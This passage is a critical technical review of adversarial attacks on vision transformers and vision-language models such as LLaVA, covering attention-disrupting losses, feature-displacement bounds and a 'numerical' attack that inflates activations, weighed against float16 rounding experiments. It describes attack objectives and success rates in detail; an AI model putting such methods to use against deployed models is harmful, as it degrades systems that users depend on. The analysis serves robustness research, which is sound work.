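Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, add a term for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer's tokens exchange information. In each attention head (a component of a layer, unrelated to the task heads above), every token has a row of weights that sum to one and determine how much it takes from each token. Silva and colleagues measure the overlap between the clean weights $A$ and the perturbed weights $A'$ in the last layer:

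$$L_{\text{att}} = \sum_{h} \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{r=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} A_{h,r,c}\, A'_{h,r,c}.$$

The sums run over the attention heads $h$ and all pairs among the $n$ patch tokens, excluding the class token. Since no weight is negative, the overlap can approach zero only if each token's attention shifts away from almost everything it attended to before. Minimising the overlap therefore redirects attention to parts of the image that had received little of it.

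The second term is the Euclidean distance between the clean and perturbed embeddings, the feature vectors that the encoder produces. At each of 250 steps, Silva and colleagues reweight this term to be as large as the attention term. Otherwise, the larger term could dominate the gradient.

Their formula adds the two terms and minimises the sum. As written, this would pull the embeddings together, although their stated aim is to push them apart. Elsewhere they describe the embedding part of the attack as minimising a dot product, which would fit that aim. The program they ran presumably either minimises the dot product or subtracts the distance, but the published equations aren't enough to confirm this.

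### Does the displacement reach the language model?

A vision-language model's alignment layer could in principle remove the displacement before it reaches the language model. Mei and colleagues prove that a linear alignment layer of the right shape cannot. Let $\Delta Z$ be the change in the patch tokens, with one row per token, and let $W$ be the layer's weight matrix. The language model's visual input then changes by $\Delta Z\,W$, and

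$$\|\Delta Z\,W\|_F \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta Z\|_F.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}(W)$, is the smallest factor by which the layer can scale a vector. If it is greater than zero, the layer never maps a nonzero displacement to zero.

An alignment layer is certain to pass on a displacement of its input features only if it has at least as many outputs as inputs and has full rank, so that it does not collapse any direction. LLaVA's alignment layer meets the first condition because it maps 1,024 dimensions to 4,096. Mei and colleagues measured a smallest singular value of about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so at least about 60% of the displacement's length would get through. Minimising the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features also ensures that there is a displacement to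 pass on, because once the cosine reaches zero, the features have moved by at least their own clean length.

The linear assumption fits the original LLaVA better than LLaVA-1.5, the version used in the experiments. LLaVA-1.5's projector has two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them, so the smallest singular value of one matrix does not give a bound for the whole projector. The bound also applies to any displacement, including one from random noise, and it shows only that the displacement reaches the language model's input, not that it changes the answer.

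It is also hard to reconcile with Mei and colleagues' reason for preferring cosine. They suggest that an attack on Euclidean distance may concentrate on a few feature dimensions to which the alignment layer is insensitive. By their own bound, at least 60% of that displacement should still pass through the layer. The layer may amplify other directions much more, in which case their explanation would be partly right. An attack on distance may also favor changes that leave the meaning of the features intact, as when the attacker raises $x_3$ in the small example.

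### Why attacks on the class token reach patch tokens weakly

An attacker could perturb the image so as to displace the class token and hope that the patch tokens move with it. Mei and colleagues argue that they will move only a little. If $\Delta z_{\text{cls}}$ is the displacement of the class token and $\Delta Z$ the resulting displacement of the $n$ patch tokens, their second proposition is that

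$$\frac{\|\Delta Z\|_F}{\|\Delta z_{\text{cls}}\|_2} \;\le\; \frac{3 + \epsilon_V}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where they take $\epsilon_V$ to be much smaller than 1. For an encoder with 256 patch tokens, the ratio would be about 0.19.

The proof follows a perturbation backwards and then forwards through one attention layer. It assumes attention is almost uniform, so each token gives every token a weight of about $1/(n+1)$. A transformer layer also adds each token's old value to its new one, which gives the class token a direct path to its own earlier value.

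In the backward direction, nearly all of the perturbation follows this direct path, and each patch token receives only about $1/(n+1)$ of it. In the forward direction, each patch token keeps its own small change and takes small shares from the perturbed class token and from all the slightly perturbed patches. Each of these three contributions is at most about $1/(n+1)$ of the original perturbation, so together they change each patch token by at most about $3/(n+1)$ of it. The Frobenius norm of $n$ such changes is $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of one, or roughly $3/\sqrt{n}$.

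The number 3 comes from assuming that the value matrix, which transforms what tokens pass to one another, stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 1. Mei and colleagues measured 1.23 in the last layer of the encoder. Putting that into their formula gives $2(1.23) + 1.23^2 \approx 3.97$, so $\epsilon_V$ is close to 1, and the bound for 256 patches rises from 0.19 to about 0.25, which is still well below 1.

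The assumption that attention is nearly uniform is more doubtful. If a token's clean attention were perfectly uniform, it would overlap almost equally with any other attention row, because every row sums to one. Silva and colleagues' attention term would then have almost no gradient. Yet an attack using only that term succeeded on more than 80% of images on three vision transformers. Mei and colleagues studied different encoders, but the result suggests that attention in the last layer of a trained vision transformer can be far from uniform.

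A vision transformer starts with the same learned class token for every image, so a change in the pixels can reach the class token only through the patch tokens. But the proof traces most of the perturbation back along the class token's own path and assumes that it keeps its size through all the earlier layers. No change to the pixels could produce that perturbation at the network's input, so any real attack on the class token must disturb patch tokens along the way. The proposition also assumes that one attack displaces the class token exactly as much as the other displaces all the patch tokens together, which is not guaranteed when both have the same pixel budget.

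The experiments support the direction of the claimed effect better than its size. In Mei and colleagues' tests, attacking the class token left a CIDEr score of 43.6, attacking the patch tokens left 10.8, and attacking both left 22.0. Attacking the class token is weaker but still does substantial damage. Pulfer and colleagues also found that it severely damaged segmentation, which relies on patch tokens.

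### Displaced features can leave the answer unchanged

A head usually leaves much of the feature space unused. For example, a small DINOv2 model produces a vector of 384 features for each token. If a linear classifier sorts such a vector into 20 classes, its prediction depends only on the differences between class scores, which vary along at most 19 directions. A displacement of any size confined to the other 365 directions would not change the prediction. A language model can also leave visual information unused by answering from the question alone.

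The singular-vector experiments show that the size of a feature displacement can be only loosely related to the number of labels it changes. In VGG-19, Khrulkov and Oseledets found a singular value of about 785 at one early layer, and the corresponding perturbation changed the label of 60% of images. At the next layer they tested, the singular value was about 1,275, but the perturbation changed only 33% of labels. Singular values are not strictly comparable across layers, which differ in size and scale, but an attacker who chose the layer with the larger value would have ended up with the weaker attack.

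Attacks on a single layer show a similar mismatch. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the last layer's class token in the small DINOv2 model, its cosine similarity with the clean class token fell to −0.8, and the classifier's accuracy was 7.5%. When they attacked the patch tokens instead, the class token's cosine similarity fell only to −0.3, but accuracy dropped to 0.1%.

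## How does an attack on a model's numerical behaviour work?

In a numerical attack, the attacker looks for an input that the model's arithmetic handles badly, with no reference answer or clean features to push away from. Wong and colleagues start from rounding error and end with a loss that rewards large activations, so how numerical their attack is depends on the reasoning that connects the two.

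### Rounding in float16

A floating-point number has a sign, a significand that holds its leading binary digits, and an exponent that sets its scale. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the common formats. Float16 has 10 bits for the fractional part of the significand and 5 for the exponent, while bfloat16 has 7 and 8, so bfloat16 has a wider range but fewer digits.

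Float16 stores 10 binary digits of a number's significand, and an implied leading 1 brings the total to 11. This lets it represent every whole number up to 2048, but only every second one from there to 4096. The sum 2048 + 1 falls halfway between 2048 and 2050. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose 11th digit is 0, which is 2048, so adding 1 leaves the value unchanged.

Within a format's normal range, rounding a number $x$ gives

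$$\mathrm{fl}(x) = x(1+k), \qquad |k| \le u,$$

where $u$, the unit roundoff, is the largest relative error that one rounding can cause.

| Format | Unit roundoff | First whole number it cannot store | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005 | 2,049 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | $2^{-8}$, about 0.004 | 257 | about $3 \times 10^{38}$ |
| float32 | $2^{-24}$, about 0.00000006 | 16,777,217 | about $3 \times 10^{38}$ |

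*Precision and range of three number formats.*

Because of rounding, the order of operations can change the result of a calculation. In float16, $(2048 + 1) - 2048$ gives 0, but $(2048 - 2048) + 1$ gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives a similar example for float32, in which $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change between runs. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) showed that a change in order alone can make a classifier mislabel an unperturbed input, particularly if the input lies close to the decision boundary.

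A result too large for the format overflows to infinity, and later operations can turn infinity into NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result. Float16 overflows at much smaller values than the other two formats. Overflow is still rare in language models, according to *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026), and the extreme values that could cause it always occur in the same channels, typically only 0.1% to 1% of the total.

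### Sensitivity in exact arithmetic

A network can also react strongly to a small change even when its arithmetic is exact. Wong and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer network that uses tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out towards −1 and 1. The network outputs zero when both inputs are zero. Changing the second input to $\delta$ changes the output to $-2\tanh(4\delta)$, which is roughly $-8\delta$ for small $\delta$, so an input change of 0.01 moves the output by about 0.08. Higher numerical precision would not reduce this amplification, because it comes from the network's weights.

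Rounding has a far smaller effect here. The network is most sensitive at the clean input, but rounding adds no error there because the input and output are both zero, which float16 stores exactly. After the input changes by 0.01, rounding the output to float16 adds an error of at most 0.00003, about 2,600 times smaller than the resulting change in the output. The two effects can still combine, because a sensitive network also amplifies earlier rounding errors.

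The term "numerical instability" has been used for both. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, use it only for sensitivity, meaning how much a function's output may change when its input changes. They argue that adversarial attacks are probably a symptom of this instability. They also point out that earlier defences which penalised a network's gradient were penalising its absolute condition number, a standard measure of sensitivity. By their definition, a PGD attack on a task's loss already exploits numerical instability.

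### From rounding error to activation size

Wong and colleagues divide the model into $K$ operations, which can be as small as one addition or as large as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. Let $\theta_k$ be the exact result of operation $k$ and $\hat\theta_k$ the result in the model's number format. The ideal attack would solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|\theta_k(x+\delta) - \hat\theta_k(x+\delta)\big|.$$

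Each operation receives the rounded results of earlier ones, so each gap includes inherited error as well as new error. The objective therefore already reflects both rounding and sensitivity.

Computing the exact results is infeasible. An attacker could substitute a float32 run, as Wong and colleagues do when they measure the error afterwards, but comparing against it would probably give a poor training signal. The float16 and float32 gradients would be nearly equal, so their difference would be mostly float16 rounding noise.

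They look instead for a quantity that limits the error. Take an operation $h$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the computer rounds the input, applies $h$ exactly and rounds the result to $\hat y$, then

$$\|\hat y - h(x)\| \;\le\; L\,u\,\|x\| + u\,\|h(x)\| + O(u^2).$$

Rounding the input moves it by at most $u\|x\|$, and $h$ can enlarge that by a factor of $L$, which gives the first term. The second term comes from rounding the result. The last term covers products of two rounding errors, which are small enough to ignore.

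Both main terms contain the size of a number the model computes. Wong and colleagues conclude that the attacker can raise the error by making every intermediate result larger, and they replace the ideal objective with

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|\hat\theta_k(x+\delta)\big|.$$

This proxy needs only one run of the model and no exact values.

### Does a larger activation mean a larger error?

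The bound is the largest error that rounding could cause, so an attack can raise the bound without raising the actual error. For example, float16 rounds 2049 to 2048, an error of 1. If an attacker pushed this value up to 4096, the bound would nearly double, but the error would fall to zero because float16 stores 4096 exactly.

The premise holds on average for single numbers. In float16, the average rounding error is 0.25 for values spread evenly between 1024 and 2048, and 0.5 for those between 2048 and 4096. Wong and colleagues also multiplied 300 random pairs of float16 numbers and found that the error of the product generally rose with the size of the numbers.

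Maximising size can increase one source of error while reducing another, because the bound also depends on $L$, which can fall as values grow. In the tanh network, raising the second input from 0.01 to 1 increases the output from 0.08 to almost 2, but the slope drops from about 8 to 0.01 because tanh flattens out. The part of the bound from rounding this input falls by a factor of about seven, even though the input is a hundred times larger. The bound as a whole still rises, because the output is larger and so is the error from rounding it.

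Absolute error may also be the wrong thing to maximise. If an attack doubled every activation in a layer, the absolute errors would double too, because doubling a binary floating-point number raises its exponent by one and leaves its digits unchanged. But transformers regularly pass their activations through normalisation layers, which divide them by a measure of their overall size. This would return both the activations and their errors to almost exactly what they were before the attack.

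Activations that grow unevenly are more dangerous than ones that grow evenly. When a small activation is added to a large one, rounding can erase the small one, just as 2048 + 1 rounds to 2048 in FP16. If a few activations grow much more than the rest, normalisation also shrinks the rest, which could change the model's answer. This second effect would occur even in exact arithmetic, so it is a form of functional sensitivity.

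Large values do the most harm when a later step cancels them. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes an image classifier doctored to have inflated values in its last hidden layer and a bias in the output layer that subtracts the excess. The subtraction restores the small original signal but leaves the rounding errors from the large numbers. This increased the gap between the computed and exact outputs about a millionfold, whereas the errors in naturally trained models were tiny.

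That result supports the link between size and error, but it also shows that numerical error can have little effect on accuracy. The doctored classifier was right on 98.33% of test images, compared with 98.40% for the original. Its builder could also edit the weights to create the cancellation, while an attacker who changes only pixels has to find one already in the model. A deep vision-language model running in float16 may be more fragile, so one classifier isn't enough to establish how much numerical error matters.

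Wong and colleagues found that optimising their proxy increases absolute rounding error in the models they attacked. They ran the images through Idefics3-8B, a vision-language model with about eight billion parameters, in both float32 and float16, and added up the absolute differences over all operations. The total rose as the optimisation proceeded, and it trended upward in all four models they tested.

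However, the total would rise even if the activations grew evenly and every result kept the same number of correct digits. Wong and colleagues do not report each difference divided by the size of the activation, which would remove this effect. They also do not report the same measurement for a feature attack, which would show whether the increase is specific to the numerical attack.

### Does a larger activation mean a larger change?

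The second argument for the proxy does not involve rounding. Wong and colleagues say that maximising the size of each result also tends to maximise how far it moves. If $z$ is the clean input to operation $k$ and $\gamma$ the change that reaches it, they write

$$\arg\max_{\gamma} |\theta_k(z+\gamma)| \;\approx\; \arg\max_{\gamma} |\theta_k(z+\gamma) - \theta_k(z)|,$$

on the condition that the clean value $\theta_k(z)$ is small. They accept that this will not hold for every operation and expect it to hold in aggregate.

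The two quantities differ by at most $|\theta_k(z)|$, so "small" means small compared with the change the attacker can cause. The tanh network meets the condition exactly because its clean output is zero. If an activation has a clean value of 5 and the attacker can move it anywhere between 0 and 6, maximising its size moves it to 6, a change of 1, whereas maximising displacement moves it to 0, a change of 5.

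The two arguments for the proxy therefore work best on different activations. Float16's absolute rounding error tends to be largest where activations are large, but the argument about change needs activations that start near zero. Many activations in a trained network probably do start near zero, since normalisation keeps most of them moderate, but the few channels with extreme values do not.

The two-head example shows what can go wrong when clean values are not small. The clean features are (0.6, 0.6, 1.0), and both heads output 0.8, where any positive output is correct. All three features are positive, so the attack maximises the sum of their sizes by raising every input, with most of the budget of 0.5 going to $x_3$.

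The features become about (0.79, 1.02, 5.70). Head A's output rises to 1.93 and head B's to 2.16, so both are further from an error than before. The features have moved by 4.73, nearly as far as the 5.00 that an attack on distance achieves. An attack on distance can use either sign, but an attack that maximises magnitude uses the harmless one. An attack through the whole model would add the heads' outputs to the sum, but it would still favour raising all three inputs.

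A different clean image reverses the result. If the third feature starts at −0.5 instead of 1.0, both heads output 0.5 before the attack and are still correct. The same objective then drives the third feature down to −5.20, and the heads output −0.25 and −0.02, so both fail. Maximising magnitude pushes an activation further from zero in whichever direction it already points. Whether this causes errors depends on how later layers use the activation, which the objective does not measure.

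Increasing activations can still make a real classifier favour a wrong answer, as it did with *Fast Feature Fool*. The example shows only that increasing this proxy can change the features a lot without causing a wrong answer.

### Keeping the attack's own arithmetic accurate

Rounding error also makes the attack harder to compute. Wong and colleagues found that their optimisation behaved erratically and failed to converge when they used float16 throughout, partly because the loss is a sum over a huge number of activations. A float16 total that grows by 1 at a time stops growing at 2048, and any total above the format's maximum becomes infinite.

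The attack therefore accumulates the loss in float64, a 64-bit format, and keeps a "master copy" of the perturbation in the same format so that small updates do not disappear when added to it. The victim model still runs in float16.

The gradients that come back through that model are very small, so Wong and colleagues use only their signs, as PGD does, to avoid negligible steps. This cannot recover a derivative that float16 has already rounded to zero. They also report running all optimisations with AdamW, a standard training method that rescales gradients using running averages, but do not explain how they combined it with the sign update.

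The extra precision helps the attacker find a better maximum of the proxy, but it does not show how the resulting image affects the victim model. Even if finding the image required high-precision arithmetic, the damage could come entirely from functional sensitivity.

### Other losses based on activation size

Apart from its derivation, the proxy is close to *Fast Feature Fool* and the later work on "overfiring" neurons, and the explanations of why those attacks worked did not rely on rounding error. One difference is that Mopuri and Garg use only the activations of convolutional layers, while Wong and colleagues include operations throughout the model.

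Wong and colleagues also use a plain sum, which Mopuri and Garg had found weaker than a sum of logarithms. A logarithmic version might do more damage, but it would lose the link to total absolute rounding error. Comparing the two would show which explanation better predicts harm.

In some systems, large activations are a numerical fault. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) covers networks that compute on encrypted data and use polynomials in place of functions that encryption cannot handle directly. These polynomials are reliable only within an expected range, and values outside it can grow out of control. This can happen without an attack. For example, a digit classifier trained on one collection of handwriting can overflow on another.

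To find such failures, the paper's auditing method searches for benign-looking inputs that push activations as far as possible, in either direction, from the centre of their expected range. The search has a definite criterion for success, which is whether a value leaves that range. Float16 has a comparable threshold only at its overflow limit, and Wong and colleagues do not present overflow as the cause of their results. Their example outputs are fluent but wrong answers.

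| Objective | What the attacker maximises | Measured from | Numerical event it aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fast Feature Fool* | Logarithms of mean activations | Zero | None |
| Wong and colleagues' proxy | Sizes of all intermediate results | Zero | More rounding error |
| *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* | Distance of activations from the middle of their range | Centre of the expected range | Overflow |
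| Feature attack | Distance or angle between features | Clean features | None |

*Four objectives that act on a network's internal values.*

### Driving a matrix towards singularity

Two of the three researchers behind the 2026 attack had earlier worked on an attack that makes the arithmetic fail completely. In *Beyond NaN*, Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) attack networks whose last layer solves an optimisation problem. The earlier layers compute a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ from the input, and the last layer finds the best solution that satisfies $Ax = b$.

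Such a layer depends on $A$ being far from singular. In a square singular matrix, at least one row is a combination of the others, so the equations have either no solution or infinitely many. The condition number measures how close a matrix is to this state:

$$\kappa(A) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest factors by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a singular matrix, $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero and the condition number is infinite.

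The equations $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ and $x_1 + 1.0004x_2 = 2$ have the solution (2, 0), and their matrix has a condition number of about 10,000. If the second right-hand side rises by 0.0004, the solution changes to (1, 1). This functional sensitivity occurs even in exact arithmetic. Float16 makes the problem worse by rounding 1.0004 to 1, which makes the two rows identical and the matrix singular.

Wong, Kinsey and colleagues tried three ways to find an input that makes $A$ singular. The first sets one row or column of the original matrix to zero and uses gradient descent to find an input that produces this new matrix. The second uses the nearest singular matrix as its target, which in theory should be easier to reach. The third directly increases the condition number.

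The paper tests the three on synthetic assignment problems, on Jigsaw Sudoku puzzles that the network reads from an image, and on a simulated car that sets its speed after seeing a traffic sign. The attacker could supply any valid input and was not limited to small pixel changes, although the paper also shows successful inputs that look like the originals.

| Task | Zero row or column | Nearest singular matrix | Raise condition number |
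|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 40 × 50 matrix | 100% | 0.67% | 85.33% |
| Synthetic, 50 × 50 matrix | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 100% | 6.67% | 53.33% |
| Speed planning | 100% | 0% | 0% |

*How often each attack made the optimisation layer return an undefined result.*

The attack with the best theoretical support, which constructs the nearest singular matrix, did worst because of rounding error. It requires multiplying several matrices together, and small errors in the result made it non-singular again. A row of zeros avoids this problem because every number format stores zero exactly. Gradient ascent on the condition number often stalled at a value that was high but not high enough to break the solver.

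Wong, Kinsey and colleagues then changed the network so that it raises any stretching factor below $\sigma_{\max}/B$ to that level, which keeps the condition number at or below $B$. No attack succeeded at any of the four values of $B$ tested, from 2 to 200. This is good evidence that ill-conditioning caused the failures, since the defence acts on nothing else. The 2026 paper has no equivalent test in which limiting only rounding error stops the attack.

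*Beyond NaN* also gives a reason to doubt that size is a good guide to numerical trouble. It proves that the solution of such a problem can be arbitrarily large while $A$ remains well-conditioned. For example, the equation $1 \cdot x = b$ has a condition number of 1 however large $b$ and the solution are, so large numbers clearly do not imply an unstable calculation. The paper also reports that driving the model's output to very high values by gradient descent fails as an attack on the solver. These results do not refute the later proxy, which has a different goal and adds up all intermediate results.

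### Searching for inputs that trigger numerical bugs

Software testers have looked for similar failures to fix them. *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes a search for inputs that make a trained network return NaN. The test network recognised handwritten digits and contained some deliberately unsafe operations, but neither the images in the dataset nor random search triggered an error. The successful method mutated inputs and kept those that exercised the network in new ways. *TensorFuzz* also considers using gradients instead, but says it is not obvious what objective to optimise.

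*Exposing Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning via Gradient Back-Propagation* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack tool called GRIST. The tool first lists the operations in a program that can fail, such as a logarithm, which needs a positive argument, or an exponential, which overflows when its argument exceeds about 88 in float32 or about 11 in float16. For each operation, GRIST defines a "suspect loss", the distance between the current argument and the nearest invalid value. It then uses the sign of this loss's gradient to change the input until the argument becomes invalid.

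Some of these bugs occur despite attempts to prevent them. One program added $10^{-10}$ inside a logarithm so that the argument could not reach zero. But the calculation added this number to 1 first, and in float32 the sum rounds to 1, so the argument could still reach zero.

With a limit of 30 minutes per bug, GRIST exposed 78 of 79 known or newly discovered bugs in 63 programs. It found the last one when Yan and colleagues extended the limit to an hour. GRIST changes inputs including training samples and random starting values, without limiting how different they may look. Many of these program failures occur during training, and the results do not show that an attacker could cause the same failures by faintly changing a photograph.

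*Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (2023) presents a later tool that also uses gradients. The tool had unsuccessful runs on 6 defects, compared with 19 for random search. Four of the six involved operations that pass back little or no gradient, such as a maximum or a softmax. The other two trigger a failure only when a divisor is very close to zero, so the search has to find a value in a very small range.

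Wong and colleagues say that their attack differs from GRIST because it causes gradual degradation instead of fatal errors and needs no list of vulnerable operations. Their attack therefore applies to more models, but it is also harder to verify. GRIST has succeeded when a particular operation returns NaN, whereas a wrong caption could result from rounding error, displaced features or both.

### Inputs whose effect depends on the number format

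More recent work examines inputs for which the model's answer depends on the number format. Wang and colleagues found that several open language models can respond differently to the same prompt in bfloat16 and float16, even with the same weights. Unlike the proxy, a search for such disagreements depends directly on the arithmetic, because it succeeds only if changing the format changes the behaviour.

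However, a difference in results between number formats is not enough to identify a numerical attack. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, starts from the hypothesis that ordinary adversarial recordings are more sensitive than clean ones to a change of precision. An adversarial recording computed against a model at one precision may therefore stop working at another. This is plausible because a small rounding error can reverse the result of an attack that only just crosses a decision boundary. A task-loss attack can thus depend on the number format even though its objective does not include rounding error.

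## Is rounding error what causes the damage?

If rounding error causes the damage, running the same images at higher precision should repair it. Wong and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-v1.5-7B with 200 samples each from MSCOCO (captioning) and VQAv2 (question answering). They computed each perturbation against the float16 model with a budget of 16/255, then ran the perturbed images through the same model in bfloat16 and float32. They averaged the scores over three runs.

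| Task and images | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, clean | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Captions, Gaussian noise | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| Captions, numerical attack | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.906 |
| Caption score lost to the attack | 29% | 27% | 28% |
| Questions, clean | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Questions, Gaussian noise | 0.776 | 0.779 | 0.776 |
| Questions, numerical attack | 0.706 | 0.708 | 0.727 |
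| Question score lost to the attack | 9% | 8% | 6% |

*CIDEr scores for captions and accuracy for questions, with the same perturbed images at three precisions.*

Float32's unit roundoff is 8,192 times smaller than float16's and 65,536 times smaller than bfloat16's, yet the attacked captions score almost the same in all three formats. To separate the effect of rounding from the rest, let $S_p$ be the score at precision $p$. The damage at that precision is

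$$D_p = S_p(x) - S_p(x+\delta),$$

and rounding's contribution to the float16 damage is roughly $D_{16} - D_{32}$. For captions this is −0.006, out of a total loss of 0.338. For questions it is 0.019, out of 0.063. Functional sensitivity therefore explains essentially all of the caption loss and most of the question loss.

Wong and colleagues conclude instead that rounding and functional sensitivity both contribute. They argue that the number format noticeably changes the scores of attacked images but hardly affects those of clean and noisy images. That is true for VQAv2 but not for captions, whose scores vary across the three formats by only 0.006 for attacked images, compared with 0.02 for clean images and 0.04 for noisy ones. Their other argument is that float32 raises the VQAv2 score of attacked images from 0.708 to 0.727.

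### The VQAv2 difference is worth four answers

The losses fall in the order expected from rounding error: 0.070 in bfloat16, 0.063 in float16 and 0.044 in float32. The difference of 0.019 between float16 and float32 equals just under four fully correct answers out of 200 questions. The sizes of the losses fit less well. Bfloat16's unit roundoff is eight times float16's, so if the extra loss were proportional to rounding error, bfloat16 would add about 0.15 to the float32 loss, but it adds 0.026.

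Chance could produce a difference this small. Suppose switching formats flips 14 of the 200 answers between right and wrong, with both directions equally likely. The typical net change in a single run would be $\sqrt{14}$, or nearly four answers. Averaging over three runs would reduce this only if different answers changed each time. The standard deviations that Wong and colleagues report, about 0.01 or less for these two scores, measure the variation between runs and don't include the uncertainty from testing only 200 questions.

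The main experiment gives another reason for caution. On 500 VQAv2 questions, with the same model and budget, the attacked images scored 0.746 and the clean ones 0.747. If the 200 questions were among those 500, the attacked images must have produced about 12 fewer correct answers on the 200 and about 12 more on the other 300. The VQAv2 results are compatible with a small contribution from rounding or none.

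Equal average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares software packages that run the same language model and finds that two can reach the same accuracy while getting different questions right. Rounding may likewise have improved some of LLaVA's captions and worsened others. An image-by-image comparison would show whether it did, but Wong and colleagues report only averages.

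The float32 run may also have been less precise than standard float32. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), a study of unstable predictions in text classifiers, describes a software library that runs float32 matrix multiplications at reduced precision on the graphics processor's specialised units. On recent Nvidia hardware, this reduced-precision mode can keep as few as 10 fraction bits of each input, the same as float16, although it adds up the products more precisely. Wong and colleagues used recent Nvidia processors and do not say whether this mode was off.

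### Why rising error need not matter

Wong and colleagues' other evidence for rounding is a plot for Idefics3-8B, in which the total absolute difference between float16 and float32 runs rises as the attack proceeds. That difference would rise even if the activations only grew uniformly.

Normalisation layers remove much of that growth before it can affect the answer. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) bounds the error after such a layer. If $x$ is the exact input, $\hat{x}$ the input the computer actually has and $N$ the normalisation, then, leaving out second-order terms,

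$$\|\mathrm{fl}(N(\hat{x})) - N(x)\|_\infty \;\le\; \delta_N\,\|N(x)\|_\infty + (1+\delta_N)\,\kappa\,\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty.$$

The first term is the layer's own rounding error, where $\delta_N$ is a small multiple of the unit roundoff. This error depends on the size of the normalised output, which stays the same however large the input is. The second term is the error carried over from earlier operations, multiplied by the layer's sensitivity $\kappa$.

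If an attack multiplies all of $x$ by 10, the inherited rounding error grows about tenfold. The layer then divides by a size ten times larger, so $\kappa$ falls to a tenth and the product of the two stays the same. The plotted total still includes the larger error at every operation before the normalisation.

Attention is one place where absolute error can matter. A transformer scores each pair of tokens and uses a softmax to turn the scores into attention weights. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) shows that the bound on rounding error in these scores grows with the size of the scores and of the vectors that produce them. The softmax passes on at most half of the error in the scores to the weights, measured in Euclidean norm.

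However, the softmax depends on the absolute differences between scores, so rounding is riskier when scores are large. Between 512 and 1,024, float16 stores numbers in steps of 0.5, and rounding can shift a score by up to 0.25. If it shifts two scores in opposite directions, the ratio of their attention weights changes by a factor of up to $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. For scores between 4 and 8, the ratio changes by at most about 0.4%. A plot of the error in attention scores alone would therefore be a better guide to possible harm than a total over all operations. In LLaVA's language model, the vectors used to compute these scores come from normalised activations, which limits how far an attack can enlarge them.

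The accumulated error trends upwards in LLaVA too, but the precision experiment shows that removing nearly all of it leaves the caption loss intact.

### What rounding does without an attacker

Rounding alone can change what a language model writes. A server usually processes several prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how the sums are rounded. In an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines concludes that the same prompt can get different answers mainly because batch size changes with server load.

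The effect can be large for models that write long chains of reasoning. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The models always chose the most probable next token, so exact arithmetic would have given identical outputs. One test used AIME'24, which has only 30 competition mathematics problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviation of accuracy on this test across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in float32.

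On the larger MATH500 benchmark, more than 90% of the same model's outputs diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32. Yet the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 1.04 points in bfloat16 and 0.12 in float32. Outputs that diverged often still reached equally correct answers, or the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out.

The figures are smaller for models that do not reason at length. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Yuan and colleagues limited to 2,048 output tokens instead of 32,768, had a standard deviation of 0.83 points on MATH500 in bfloat16 and 0.36 in float16. LLaVA's captions and answers are even shorter, so a small difference has few steps in which to grow. All these tests used only text, so they are only a rough guide to vision-language models.

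Feeding a model's output back in another form can make it more sensitive. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) tests Soft Thinking, a method that gives the model a weighted blend of likely tokens at each step instead of a single chosen token. Changing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 256 school mathematics problems, and 6.2% of the answers changed between right and wrong. The model solved only 22% to 30% of these problems. In another test, two models solved 90 and 96 of 96 problems, and a comparable change altered none of their answers.

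These results make it plausible that rounding changes some answers in a float16 vision-language model, but they do not explain a consistent 27% fall in caption score. Ordinary rounding does not systematically favour wrong answers, so it mostly raises some scores and lowers others. On LLaVA's clean images, changing the number format moved the caption score by at most 0.02, while the attack lowered it by 0.34.

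### Rounding matters most near a tie

Yuan and colleagues trace the divergence to steps at which two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one set-up, and 46.64% and 46.65% in another. This small shift changed which word the model chose, and everything it wrote afterwards depended on that word.

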